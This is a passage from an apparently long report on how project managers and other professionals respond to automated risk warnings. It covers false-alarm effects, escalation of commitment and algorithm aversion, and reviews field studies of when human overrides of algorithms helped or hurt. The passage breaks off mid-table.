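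The students learned after every image whether they had been right, so the explanation can't simply be that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. The journal version, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), reports the same pattern in response times but not in the students' own ratings. If project officials respond the same way, false alarms from the sensitive system could make them doubt its green ratings, which are more accurate than the strict system's.

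An experiment with pilots suggests the opposite. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), student pilots did a steering task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. Twelve used an alert that made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters, and another twelve used one that made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots with more false alarms steered more accurately and were far better at detecting conflicts, scoring 3.4 against 1.9 on a scale where 0 means guessing, but they responded about a second slower in some conditions.

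Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement, and the two groups were in separate experiments. Alert accuracy may explain some of the disagreement with Dixon and colleagues, since about 70% of the pilots' false-alarm-prone alerts were correct, compared with 56% of the students' alarms. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to settings where trouble is rare and well under half of alerts are correct, which describes many project portfolios.

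Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms made people rely less on silence, the absence of an alarm. Their experiments were a weak test, however, because silence became more reliable as the alarms became less reliable. Overall, there is stronger evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on alarms than that they also reduce trust in silence.

### Controllers and drivers

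The cry-wolf effect is harder to find among professionals at work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 alerts at five air traffic control facilities. The alerts warned that two aircraft might come too close, and 47% were false. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late. The study compared only five facilities, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

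The controllers often acted before the alert appeared because they were already watching the aircraft. Similarly, a project manager who is often on site may know about a problem before the software flags it. A senior official overseeing hundreds of projects has much less independent information, so false alarms could affect that official's decisions more.

Other estimates of false alerts in air traffic control are higher. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts in control centres that handle aircraft between airports. These estimates were based partly on how often controllers responded, so they are a poor guide to whether controllers ignored alerts that mattered.

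Recent experiments with drivers found that people may ignore even fairly accurate warnings. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed 46 drivers short dashcam videos that all contained a hazard. Beeps helped them locate it faster, even though some beeps came late and 20% of the videos in that part of the test had no beep. Another 48 drivers watched videos with and without hazards, so false alarms were possible. The beeps no longer helped, even in the group for which 80% of the beeps were correct.

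The cry-wolf effect may not be as strong as it looks, because the drivers were already locating about 93% of the hazards correctly, which left little room for improvement. Adding videos without hazards also made hazards less common, so the false alarms may not have been the only cause. A warning is more likely to be useful when the project manager doesn't already see the problem clearly.

### How unreliable an aid can be

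In a 2007 synthesis of 16 studies, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find the level of reliability below which an aid is worse than none. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe the work in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons by whether the aid had significantly improved or worsened people's performance, then fitted a line relating those scores to the share of the aid's outputs that were correct. The line crossed from harm to benefit when 70% of outputs were correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

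Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect. They put the crossing point at 65%, but their interval was much wider, from 39% to 72%. The 70% figure is therefore a rough average across studies of cockpits, baggage screening and laboratory searches.

It is also a poor test for project software, because it counts every case where the system correctly gives no warning as a success. By this measure the sensitive system is 84.5% accurate, the strict one is 90.5% accurate, and a system that never gave a warning would be 90% accurate. All three pass easily, and the sensitive system ranks last even though its warnings are worth the most.

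There is no universal minimum for positive predictive value either. Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable link between it and how much people benefited from an aid. In one visual search experiment in their collection, an aid helped students even though only 23% of its alerts were correct. Whether such an aid is worth using depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a miss causes, and both vary by task.

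### Graded warnings

A graded warning has more than two levels, such as green, amber and red. Suppose the sensitive and strict systems are the same software with different thresholds, so that the strict system's 19 warnings are all among the sensitive system's 43. The department could mark those 19 projects red and the other 24 amber. The overrun rate would be 53% among the red projects and 25% (6 projects) among the amber ones.

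When a true warning saves 5 units, both colours are above the 20% threshold and deserve a review. The colours then mainly help decide which projects to review first. If a true warning saved only 3 units, the threshold would be 33%, and the department should review only the red projects. Doing so would gain 11 units, compared with 5 for reviewing all 43 projects. Colours can guide decisions this way only if they reflect the chance of trouble, but Hong Kong's bands reflect how unusual a project's spending is.

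People don't always make good use of the extra information in graded alarms. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment in which graded alarms improved decisions when participants had no other information to check. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a middle warning level for pilots who could look at the traffic themselves. When the alert produced misses and false alarms about equally often, the graded version made the pilots' steering slightly worse.

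Changing how an aid displays its confidence may not help much. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a Flinders University thesis, compared formats including confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions. The aid improved people's judgements, but in every format they benefited much less than they could have.

### Warnings that take years to prove right or wrong

Most of these experiments gave people hundreds of decisions and quick feedback, and some told them exactly how reliable the aid was. A project manager may see only a few warnings a year. If the sensitive system gave many managers three warnings each, and the outcomes were independent, about a quarter of the managers would see only false alarms. They could easily conclude that the system was worthless. A department that records the outcomes of all 43 warnings can judge it much better.

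In an experiment reported in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), eighty students inspected products with an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. The researchers designed the task so that only the better aid would outperform the students. Students relied too little on the better aid, but they relied on it more, and performed better, when they learned the result of every decision. Students with the worse aid followed some of its advice, and feedback did not stop them from doing so. Managers get feedback on an overrun warning much later, and it may mislead them, since a correct warning can look false if someone acted on it in time.

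The findings about response times matter little for projects, because managers can take seconds or even days to respond to a warning about next year's budget. The findings about checking are more relevant, and suggest that managers with time to investigate may tolerate many false alarms, but that a backlog of other work could make them start ignoring warnings again or following them without checking.

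Project reviews are less conclusive than the checks in those experiments, because a supplier may hide a problem or the trouble may not have started yet. If a review uncovered only half of the overruns that a warning correctly predicted, it would be worthwhile only when the chance of trouble was above 40%. Following up every warning would then lose 3 units with the sensitive system but still gain 6 with the strict one.

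## Why managers delay or dismiss warnings about their own projects

The students in the alarm experiments had no stake in the containers they were inspecting. By the time a warning arrives, a project manager has usually argued for the project, promised a finish date and spent much of the money, so a correct warning also reflects badly on the manager's own decisions.

Researchers use the term escalation of commitment for continuing to invest in a failing course of action despite evidence that it is failing. The psychologist Barry Staw began this line of research in 1976. Werner Meyer (2013), in *The psychology of project termination*, puts the number of causes that researchers have since suggested at 34. (Joachim Meyer, who studied alarms, is a different researcher.)

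### Reasons to keep going

The best-known cause is sunk cost, which is money already spent that can't be recovered. If a department can't recover the HK$200 million it has paid towards a school, that money is gone whether the work continues or stops, so it shouldn't affect the decision. But in experiments, people are more willing to put money into a poor investment if they have already put a lot into it.

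People who chose a project also have a reason to defend the choice. Staw argued that they may play down bad results to make their decision look sensible, and called this self-justification. If so, a manager who inherited a project should accept a warning more readily than the manager who proposed the project.

The effect of being close to completion is hard to separate from the effect of sunk cost, because spending and progress usually rise together. Near the end, people may treat finishing as the goal, even if the project will no longer do what it was meant to do. Werner Meyer cites researchers who argue that decision-makers hide more bad news as completion approaches. A prediction tool that relies on their reports would then have worse data late in a project.

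To study optimism, Werner Meyer gave 482 people involved in projects a scenario about a project they had supposedly recommended. About half of them were part-time postgraduate students at two South African universities. The project had a planned cost of $25 million, a 15-month schedule and an expected return of 30%, but it was now heading for $33.5 million and 19 months. The amount already spent varied across five groups, from $5 million to $27.5 million. Overall, 64% of participants chose to continue the project.

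Those who continued tended to agree that the project could still recover its original schedule and budget, and that it would bring more benefits than the business case promised. Nothing in the scenario supported either belief. But they gave these reasons after deciding, so their optimism may have been a justification for the choice rather than its cause.

The 64% is also weaker evidence of escalation than it looks. A 30% return on $25 million makes the finished project worth $32.5 million, so at a cost of $33.5 million it would lose $1 million overall. But the company has already spent $20 million, so its choice is between paying another $13.5 million to receive $32.5 million, a gain of $19 million, and stopping, which would recover only $10 million in equipment and materials.

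The table repeats this calculation for each group, assuming the delay doesn't reduce the project's value. The last column shows the result if the company could move the freed money into other projects that return 30%.

| Spent so far | Gain from finishing | Gain from stopping | Gain from stopping if freed money earns 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $4.0m | $2.5m | $11.8m |
| $10m | $9.0m | $5.0m | $13.6m |
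| $15m | $14.0m | $7.5m | $15.3m |
| $20m | $19.0m | $10.0m | $17.1m |
| $27.5m | $26.5m | $14.0m | $20.0m |

If the company had no better use for the money, finishing was the right choice for every group. If it could earn 30% elsewhere, stopping was better for the first three groups and finishing for the last two. A manager who accepts an accurate overrun warning and carries on may therefore have calculated correctly.

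### The deaf effect

Some early signs of trouble go unnoticed. *Identifying and acting on early warning signs in complex projects*, a study covering Australia, Norway and the United Kingdom, remarks that people don't seem to be very good at picking them up. In other cases someone reports the trouble, but the decision-maker ignores or overrules the report. Researchers who study IT projects call this the deaf effect.

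*Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?* (Keil and Mähring, 2010) describes how the FBI spent $170 million on an electronic system for criminal case files. The bureau removed an internal whistleblower who had tried to draw attention to the failing project, then hired a consultant to review it. In March 2004 the FBI's director told a congressional subcommittee that the bureau had corrected the problems. The consultant reported in January 2005 that the software was essentially unusable, and the FBI cancelled it.

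A decision-maker can also respond to every warning and still commit more to the project. Keil and Mähring studied a European bank that was replacing its deposit system. After the first critical reports, the steering committee asked for better reporting and replaced the project manager, but it never settled a disagreement about what kind of system the bank was building. Outside consultants had reviewed the project twice by the time its forecast cost reached 2.5 times the approved budget. IT experts then assured the committee that the uncertainties were lower than ever and the alternatives riskier, and it voted unanimously to continue.

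The work stopped only when the IT director, under pressure to cut costs, proposed scrapping the project. The incoming chief executive removed all non-essential functions and reorganised the team, and the bank ended up with a reliable system. The bank's most expensive mistake may have been continuing for so long without changing the plan. A department that measured only whether managers responded to warnings would have rated this committee well.

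### Managers who had used AI

The most direct evidence on project managers and AI warnings comes from Kockum's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Understanding project managers' behaviour when using artificial intelligence for project control*. Kockum interviewed 22 people with experience of using AI to monitor projects and identifies two patterns. In the "Wait Effect", the AI indicates trouble and the manager holds off acting, which can lead to escalation. In "Override AI bias", the manager goes against the AI to stop a project from escalating. Kockum describes this to one interviewee as a manager believing that something is wrong when the AI doesn't indicate it.

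"Bias" is a misleading name for the second pattern, because a manager who finds a real problem on a green project and steps in has avoided an error of omission. The published transcripts, *Interview data*, also use the label inconsistently. In one transcript, the label marks a remark about teams that ignore the AI's analysis because they think their project is special, which could equally describe dismissing a correct warning.

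Several interviewees described waiting rather than acting on signs of trouble. One IT consultant said that moving people around after a red rating could set off an irreversible chain of reactions, and that problems sometimes sort themselves out. A second consultant, whose firm offers a prediction tool, said that waiting was the default and that they would need quite a lot of evidence to act. A manager at a software company thought it took more courage to interrupt a project than to let it run. Another interviewee answered "Well I am in denial I guess" when asked how they behaved while sunk costs were influencing a project.

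Waiting can be reasonable, however. In the alarm examples, 37% of the sensitive system's warnings were correct, a review cost 1 unit and acting on a true warning saved 5. Reviewing immediately gains about 0.86 units per warning on average. If waiting a month would show for certain which warnings were correct but reduce the saving from 5 units to 4, the department could review only the projects in real trouble and gain about 1.12 units per warning. If the wait reduced the saving to 3, the gain would be only 0.74, and acting at once would be better.

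Waiting is worthwhile when the manager expects useful evidence soon, such as a test result or a delivery, and the delay does little damage. A project controller in *Interview data* described similar reasoning. Their team looks for the root cause of a warning, then asks whether it must act now or can wait to see if conditions change. The two consultants gave no sign of waiting for anything in particular.

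### Uniqueness, explanations and data

One of four conditions that Kockum says influence these patterns is the belief that a project is unique. Interviewees spoke of a project as "our little baby" and said that people sometimes cite its special character as a reason not to trust the AI. This argument can be sound. The project controller's organisation occasionally removes a project from its database for being too unusual, and a model trained on the rest would have little basis for assessing a similar project. But almost any manager can make the argument, including those whose projects later overrun.

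Explaining a warning can also affect whether managers accept it. An analytics team at a bank scored 800 to 900 live projects and predicted each score six weeks ahead. Its leader said that the model predicted a fall when a progress report contained the words "impact on customer", even if the manager had written "no" in front of them. The team wouldn't pass such a reason on, because it would mean nothing to a manager. This left managers with a black box, but they would probably have dismissed the warning if they had known the reason, even though the phrase had accompanied trouble on earlier projects. An explanation can thus make it easier for managers to reject a warning, sometimes wrongly.

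The third condition is changing data. Two interviewees trusted data from the live project more than older data, so their confidence in the AI could grow as the work went on, but they would then have less time to act. An interviewee from a construction forecasting company said that teams on projects that finished under budget could predict the outcome accurately about a third of the way through, while teams on projects that overran could not do so until two thirds of the way through. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, and the interviewee gave few details of the analysis.

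The last condition is that the manager and the tool have different information. The project controller's organisation couldn't afford to feed all its data into the tool, so the team asked what each warning had left out. At the bank, some projects had low scores only because their managers hadn't updated the records, so those managers could correctly dismiss warnings that their own neglect had caused. Other managers kept moving risk review dates forward without addressing the risks, which made the model less reliable for everyone.

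Kockum suggests that trust in AI can reduce these biases, but that trust would help only if the tool were reliable. Otherwise, it could replace escalation with automation bias. The consultant with the prediction tool warned of a vicious cycle in which people act on the model's warnings, trust it more as a result, and keep following it after its suggestions become poor.

These interviews are better evidence of the reasons managers give than of how often they ignore warnings. Interviewees were recalling their own behaviour, and some were consultants or vendors talking partly about clients. The interviews began in January 2020, before language-model tools were in common use, and one interviewee described their system as basically a decision tree.

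The transcripts also don't reliably record what people said. Kockum's analytical labels appear inside the answers, and the sentence about the "little baby" appears almost word for word in two people's interviews. He also showed one participant diagrams of his theory and asked whether they were accurate. The participant said they were, but that is weak confirmation.

*A Trust-Based Framework for Explainable AI in Project Management Information Systems* (Mahmoudi Moghaddam, 2026) reports similar findings from interviews with ten construction project managers in Finland in February and March 2026. The managers would reject even analytically sound recommendations that ignored site conditions, such as bad weather or a late subcontractor. Their reasons for distrust included unexplained outputs (mentioned 26 times), past errors (18 times) and conflicts with site conditions (18 times). They wanted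 explanations partly so that they could defend their decisions to clients. With only ten participants, the counts are a rough guide to what managers talk about.

### The reputation of people who carry on

Stopping a project can also make a manager look unreliable. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) recruited 3,888 people for three online experiments and analysed data from the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks. In the first experiment, participants read about a chief executive whose company had completed 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive finished the product anyway, and others read that the executive abandoned it to limit the company's losses.

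The executive who carried on received higher ratings for integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The gap in perceived ability was smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants also rated this executive as funnier, so part of the effect may have come from a generally better impression.

The second experiment used real money. Participants could send some of it to a partner who, they were told, had faced the same decision. The amount sent would triple, and the partner could return a share. The partners were fictitious, but participants sent 60% to those described as having carried on and 47% to those described as having stopped. In the third experiment, participants made the decision themselves. Those who carried on later returned 35% of the money, against 31% for those who stopped. The trust therefore had some basis, perhaps because people who value keeping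 commitments are more likely both to carry on and to return money.

Participants were no more likely to carry on when they thought others could see their choice. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may already have absorbed how others would judge them. The experiments show that escalation can earn trust, but not that people escalate for that reason. The observers were strangers reading a short story, and a board that has watched a project stay red for six months could be less impressed by persistence.

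### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Some managers may reject a warning because it comes from a machine. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when that advice is more accurate than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described it in 2015 after five experiments. In several of them, participants used application details to predict how well MBA students would do. Participants were first shown how accurate a statistical model's forecasts had been, how accurate a person's had been, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it predict more accurately than the person.

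Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people relied more, on average, on the same advice when they were told it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. They called this algorithm appreciation. Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and revised it after receiving the advice. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals with forecasting experience relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

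The results are compatible, because Logg's participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail. Noah Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. The same year, Chiara Longoni and colleagues found that patients resisted medical AI partly because they expected it to overlook what was unusual about them. Managers similarly expect AI to overlook what is unusual about their projects.

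Experienced project managers meet several of the conditions for algorithm aversion. They have their own forecasts, they have probably seen false alarms, and they may consider the project special. A manager who is new to both the project and the tool could easily favour the tool's warnings over their own judgement. Rejecting a warning counts as aversion only if the tool is more accurate than the manager, which isn't always true.

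Explaining a tool's benefits may make people more willing to use it. FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which a general explanation of the benefits increased use more than a technical one. Almost 80% of the participants who requested the algorithm's advice gave it some weight. The main obstacle was therefore getting people to request advice, but risk warnings usually arrive unrequested.

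### A warning from a machine or from a colleague

Kockum's interviewees disagreed about how easy a machine is to ignore. The project controller's team examined the tool's warnings more closely than a colleague's, because the tool might lack relevant information. A colleague can also answer follow-up questions. People can adjust a machine until its warnings stop bothering them. The consultant with the prediction tool said that after a poor performance the team raised the probability needed to trigger a warning. This may be a sensible correction, but a team in denial could do the same.

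A colleague's warning may never reach the person who can act on it. The interviewee from the forecasting company said that each manager tries to fix a problem before reporting it and plays it down in the report, so executives hear of it at least three months late. The consultant with the prediction tool had heard of people avoiding meetings to keep bad schedule news from a project manager. Software that sends ratings directly to senior officials, as Hong Kong's did, avoids some of this filtering, but it still depends on the records people enter.

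People may also find a machine less irritating than a boss. The manager at the software company said that colleagues didn't seem to mind a chatbot reminding them about missing timesheets, although they made fun of it. But a timesheet reminder doesn't threaten anyone's reputation, so they might react differently to a warning that their project was failing.

An organisation's rules can matter more than where the warning comes from. An interviewee in telecoms said that staff "just can't refuse" what the system shows, because a manager would come and ask why. Staff could decide how to solve the problem but had to deal with it.

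Experiments with human advisers show that a warning can overcome escalation. In one by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, people put more into a failing project when experts recommended continuing and pulled back when experts recommended withdrawal. Arno Nuijten, Mark Keil and Harry Commandeur found in 2016 that people were more likely to heed bad news about an IT project when they saw the messenger as a partner rather than an opponent. Managers could likewise resist warnings from an AI tool if they see it as head office's way of checking up on them.

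Direct tests with AI are harder to find. *The Role of AI Agents for De-Escalating Commitment in Digital Innovation Projects* (Marx, Ampel and Lazarine, 2021) describes the effect of AI advice on escalation as understudied and proposes a randomised experiment using fictional project decisions, but reports no results. To compare a machine with a colleague, researchers would also need to give people already committed to a project the same warning, labelled as coming from one or the other, which is the method Logg and colleagues used.

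## When overriding the machine improves the decision

An override is a person's decision to depart from the machine's recommendation, for example by dismissing a warning or stepping in on a project that the software rates green. Many organisations leave the final decision to a person in the hope that overrides will catch the machine's mistakes. The usual argument for this has three premises:

1. Managers know things about a case that the model doesn't.
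2. They can tell when that knowledge should change the decision.
3. They use the power to override mainly in those cases.

Overrides should improve decisions if all three are true, even when the model is more accurate than the managers on average. If only the first is true, overrides can easily make decisions worse, because a manager may know about a supplier's troubles and still misjudge how much they matter, or override the model for some other reason.

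### What people know that the model doesn't

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes how Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested the argument at an American retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's tool forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales, and flagged weak sellers for removal. The company's buyers overrode more than half of these recommendations and kept the parts. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the researchers let the buyers' overrides stand in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

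*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* reports that stores that honoured merchants' overrides were 5.77% less profitable. The overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products that were new to the market, but reduced it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

New parts have little sales history for a model to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts through a dealership, so the retailer's own data include little of the early demand. The manufacturers that supply the dealers do see that demand, and the researchers learned in interviews that buyers often exchanged information with suppliers. This information is a plausible source of the gain, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect. A simple rule of never removing a new part might have worked as well.

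University advisers also seem to have information that software lacks. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied five advisers at Georgia State University who used an early-warning system to support 520 students. After each meeting, the advisers recorded which of 20 listed actions they had taken, such as correcting a student's schedule. Five of these actions were related to students' later results after the researchers allowed for the data an algorithm could have used. In their notes, the advisers mentioned money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans.

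Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly targeted using such knowledge. They stress that their test can't prove this, because an action that helped every student equally would also be related to later results, even if the advisers had chosen the students at random.

### Knowing when it matters

People often give the machine's advice similar weight whether or not they have special knowledge. Schechtman and colleagues cite research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied on an algorithm too much when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable. Suppose a manager always settles halfway between their own cost estimate and the software's. If the manager has just signed a fixed-price contract that is missing from the software's data, the final figure should be closer to the manager's estimate than to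 the software's. If the manager has no special knowledge and the software has been more accurate in the past, the figure should be closer to the software's.

People can differ widely in how well they override an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a US city, where judges could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

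*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in court decisions, suggests that some judges may do better because they are better at picking out the relevant facts. Additional information improved a predictive model's predictions of these judges' decisions but worsened its predictions for the others. However, the study covered only 62 judges.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 they began seeing a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. For some high-risk reports, which the tool labelled "mandatory", staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the data used to calculate the scores, so staff had seen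 incorrect scores for some families.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the county's records and compared them with those staff had seen. This let them study responses to false scores, which researchers couldn't ethically have shown staff on purpose. Staff investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been well chosen, because more than half of the investigated families with understated scores in that band went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

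Staff had the caller's account, which the score didn't reflect, and could look up the family's records directly, where the correct values were still available. Many had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. They saw only the score, not its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from checking the original records.

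Staff may have departed from the wrong scores more often without noticing the errors, because they judged each report mainly on the call and the records. But they didn't ignore the tool. Among reports whose recalculated scores warranted the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool's introduction to 71% afterwards. They were also less successful at spotting scores that were too high, except in the highest band. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, so the results provide little evidence of how staff would cope with a tool that was often badly wrong.

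By contrast, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

Knowing exactly what the machine leaves out may help people. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial involving 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and could see a risk score for some households, chosen at random. The score summarised the family's history but left out the new allegation. The workers knew this, and heard the allegation read aloud before they looked at the score.

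Children in households with a visible score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also fell, though the drop was only just statistically significant. The workers didn't achieve this by investigating more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that they paid more attention to siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved the workers from having to piece together the family's history, leaving them more time to consider the new allegation. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. In a simulation with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, workers with the score still did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference could have been due to chance.

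### What managers use overrides for

Even managers with useful knowledge may override the machine for reasons unrelated to that knowledge. The fashion retailer Zara introduced a tool that recommended price cuts for its end-of-season sales. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the tool raised sale revenue by 5.8%. Country managers kept the final say, and their pay rose with revenue, so the company expected them to follow the tool willingly. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that in the winter 2010 sale managers accepted only 61.0% of the tool's prices in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% where franchisees ran them.

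When managers overrode the tool, they often cut a price that it had recommended leaving alone. Before the tool arrived, they had cut prices when stock looked likely to outlast the sale and merged price groups to reduce the number of decisions, and both habits continued. In countries with Zara-owned stores, the chance of an override averaged 39%. It rose by 0.9 percentage points for each extra week that the stock was likely to last and by 2.6 points for each extra price group. In franchise countries, more price groups made overrides slightly less common, perhaps because those managers were content to leave a complicated job to the software.

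Clearing the shelves can reduce revenue, because selling fewer items at a higher price sometimes brings in more. But the managers' weekly reports showed stock and sales, not revenue. In 2011 Zara added a revenue score to the tool's screen, with no significant effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year, and acceptance in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 points relative to countries with Zara-owned stores.

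Zara made these changes everywhere at once, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. After the second change, acceptance rose most, by 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the tool least, and fell by about 5 points among those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low figures to move back towards the average. The study also didn't test whether individual overrides lost money, and a manager might have had a good reason to cut the price of a slow seller.

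An experiment at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, measured the results of overrides directly. Its algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can override it with a larger one. The managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they apply the same discount in every country, which discards what the algorithm has learned about local demand. Some also distrust the algorithm because they can't see how it works, which may be a form of algorithm aversion.

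Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two trials covering about 700,000 products. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. The researchers ranked managers' overrides by comparing the profit margins that the company's software predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. The first trial covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and included only overrides in the bottom half of this ranking. For 15 days, the company secretly blocked the overrides for a random selection of products. Revenue on those products fell by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage rise was so large partly because profit was small with the overrides in place, when one half of the sample made a profit and the other half made a loss.

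The second trial ran for 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. It blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. The table shows the effect on products that managers had tried to discount.

| Overrides blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| All | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Those ranked in the worse half | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
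| Those ranked in the better half | −51% | −32% |

The managers' better overrides were therefore valuable, but managers also made many that weren't, and the company's software could partly predict which were which. This complicates the argument that overrides work because managers have private knowledge. If the software could predict that a manager's discount would do well, the manager may not have known anything beyond what was in the software's data.

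Huelden and colleagues suggest that some of the gain may have come from managers' greater freedom to act. The pricing algorithm works under safety limits, including caps on the discount and on how far a price can move in a week, but managers could exceed those limits when a large discount was justified. Both trials were also short, and a coat that stays at full price this fortnight may need a much bigger discount at the end of the season.

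### Where a project warning fits

The table compares these cases with a warning that a project will overrun its budget.

| Decision | How good the machine was | What people knew that it didn't | When results arrived | Whether overrides helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing car parts | Better than buyers overall, weak on new parts | News from suppliers | Slowly, as a typical part sold about once a year | Only for new parts |
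| Zara sale prices | Raised revenue by 5.8% in a pilot | Occasional trends and special days | Weekly | Probably not on average |
| Zalando discounts | Strong, but working with sparse data and safety limits | Fashion trends | Within days | Those in the better half did |
| Allegheny investigations | Moderate, with some wrong scores | The call and the correct records | Over months | Probably, where scores were wrong |
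| Project overrun warning | Often unclear for a single project | Site conditions, suppliers and disputes | After months or years | Unknown |

"Moderate" for Allegheny is based on a figure of 0.72 that Grimon and Mills cite from a 2019 county report. This means that, given one child who had the outcome the model predicts and one who didn't, the model would score the first child higher 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

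Seeing results quickly didn't guarantee good overrides. Zara's managers saw new sales figures every week and still kept to their old habits. Having relevant knowledge that the model lacked seems to have mattered more, although four cases are too few to be sure.

By that standard, project managers are well placed to overrule a forecast. The Hong Kong neural network forecast costs from only three facts about a project, so almost everything a manager learned on site was information the model lacked. An unusual project also resembles a new car part, because the model has few similar cases to learn from. A routine school built by an experienced contractor is more like a mature part, so its manager needs a better reason to overrule the forecast.

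The other two premises are harder to defend because project managers get slow, sparse feedback on the warnings they dismiss and have more to protect than hotline staff do.

Under the costs assumed in the earlier alarm examples, a review was worthwhile whenever the chance of trouble was above 20%. Dismissing a false alarm saves 1 unit, while dismissing a correct warning loses 4, so managers gain from dismissing warnings only if more than 80% of those they dismiss are false.

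Since only 63% of the sensitive system's warnings are false, managers who dismissed them at random would do harm. If managers dismissed 20 warnings and 18 were false, the department would gain 10 units. If only 14 were false, it would lose 10, even though 70% of the dismissals were correct.

Managers can also override the software by asking for a review of a project that has no warning. The sensitive system gave no warning for 157 projects, and 4 of those will overrun. If managers asked for reviews of 10 of the 157 projects and found 3 of the 4 overruns, the department would gain 5 units. Such requests may deserve more trust than dismissals, because managers usually have little to gain from reporting trouble on their own projects. The requests would deserve less trust if reporting trouble were an easy way to get more money or time.

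## Augmentation, synergy and displacement: what each means and how it is measured

A department that wants to know whether a warning tool improves decisions can compare its managers' results with the tool against two baselines, the managers alone and the tool alone. Augmentation means that people do better with the machine than without it. Synergy means that they also do better than the machine alone. A tool can therefore improve managers' decisions even when it would decide better without them. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, for example, did slightly better with the 85% accurate AI than without it, but much worse than that AI would have done alone.

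The right baseline depends on what the organisation could do instead. If the law requires a person to decide, the machine alone isn't an option, so augmentation is the relevant test. A government is unlikely to let software cancel a bridge, but it could let software order a routine review of every red project. If managers can call off those reviews, the government should check whether their decisions improve on the automatic rule.

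Displacement means that a person stops doing part of a judgement for which they are still formally responsible. It describes the person's behaviour, not the quality of the result, so it can occur with or without augmentation.

### One hundred decisions

Suppose a manager and an AI each predict whether each of 100 projects will overrun. The AI is right on 80, the manager is right on 70, and both are wrong on 10. Both are therefore right on 60, only the AI is right on 20, and only the manager is right on 10.

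| | AI right | AI wrong |
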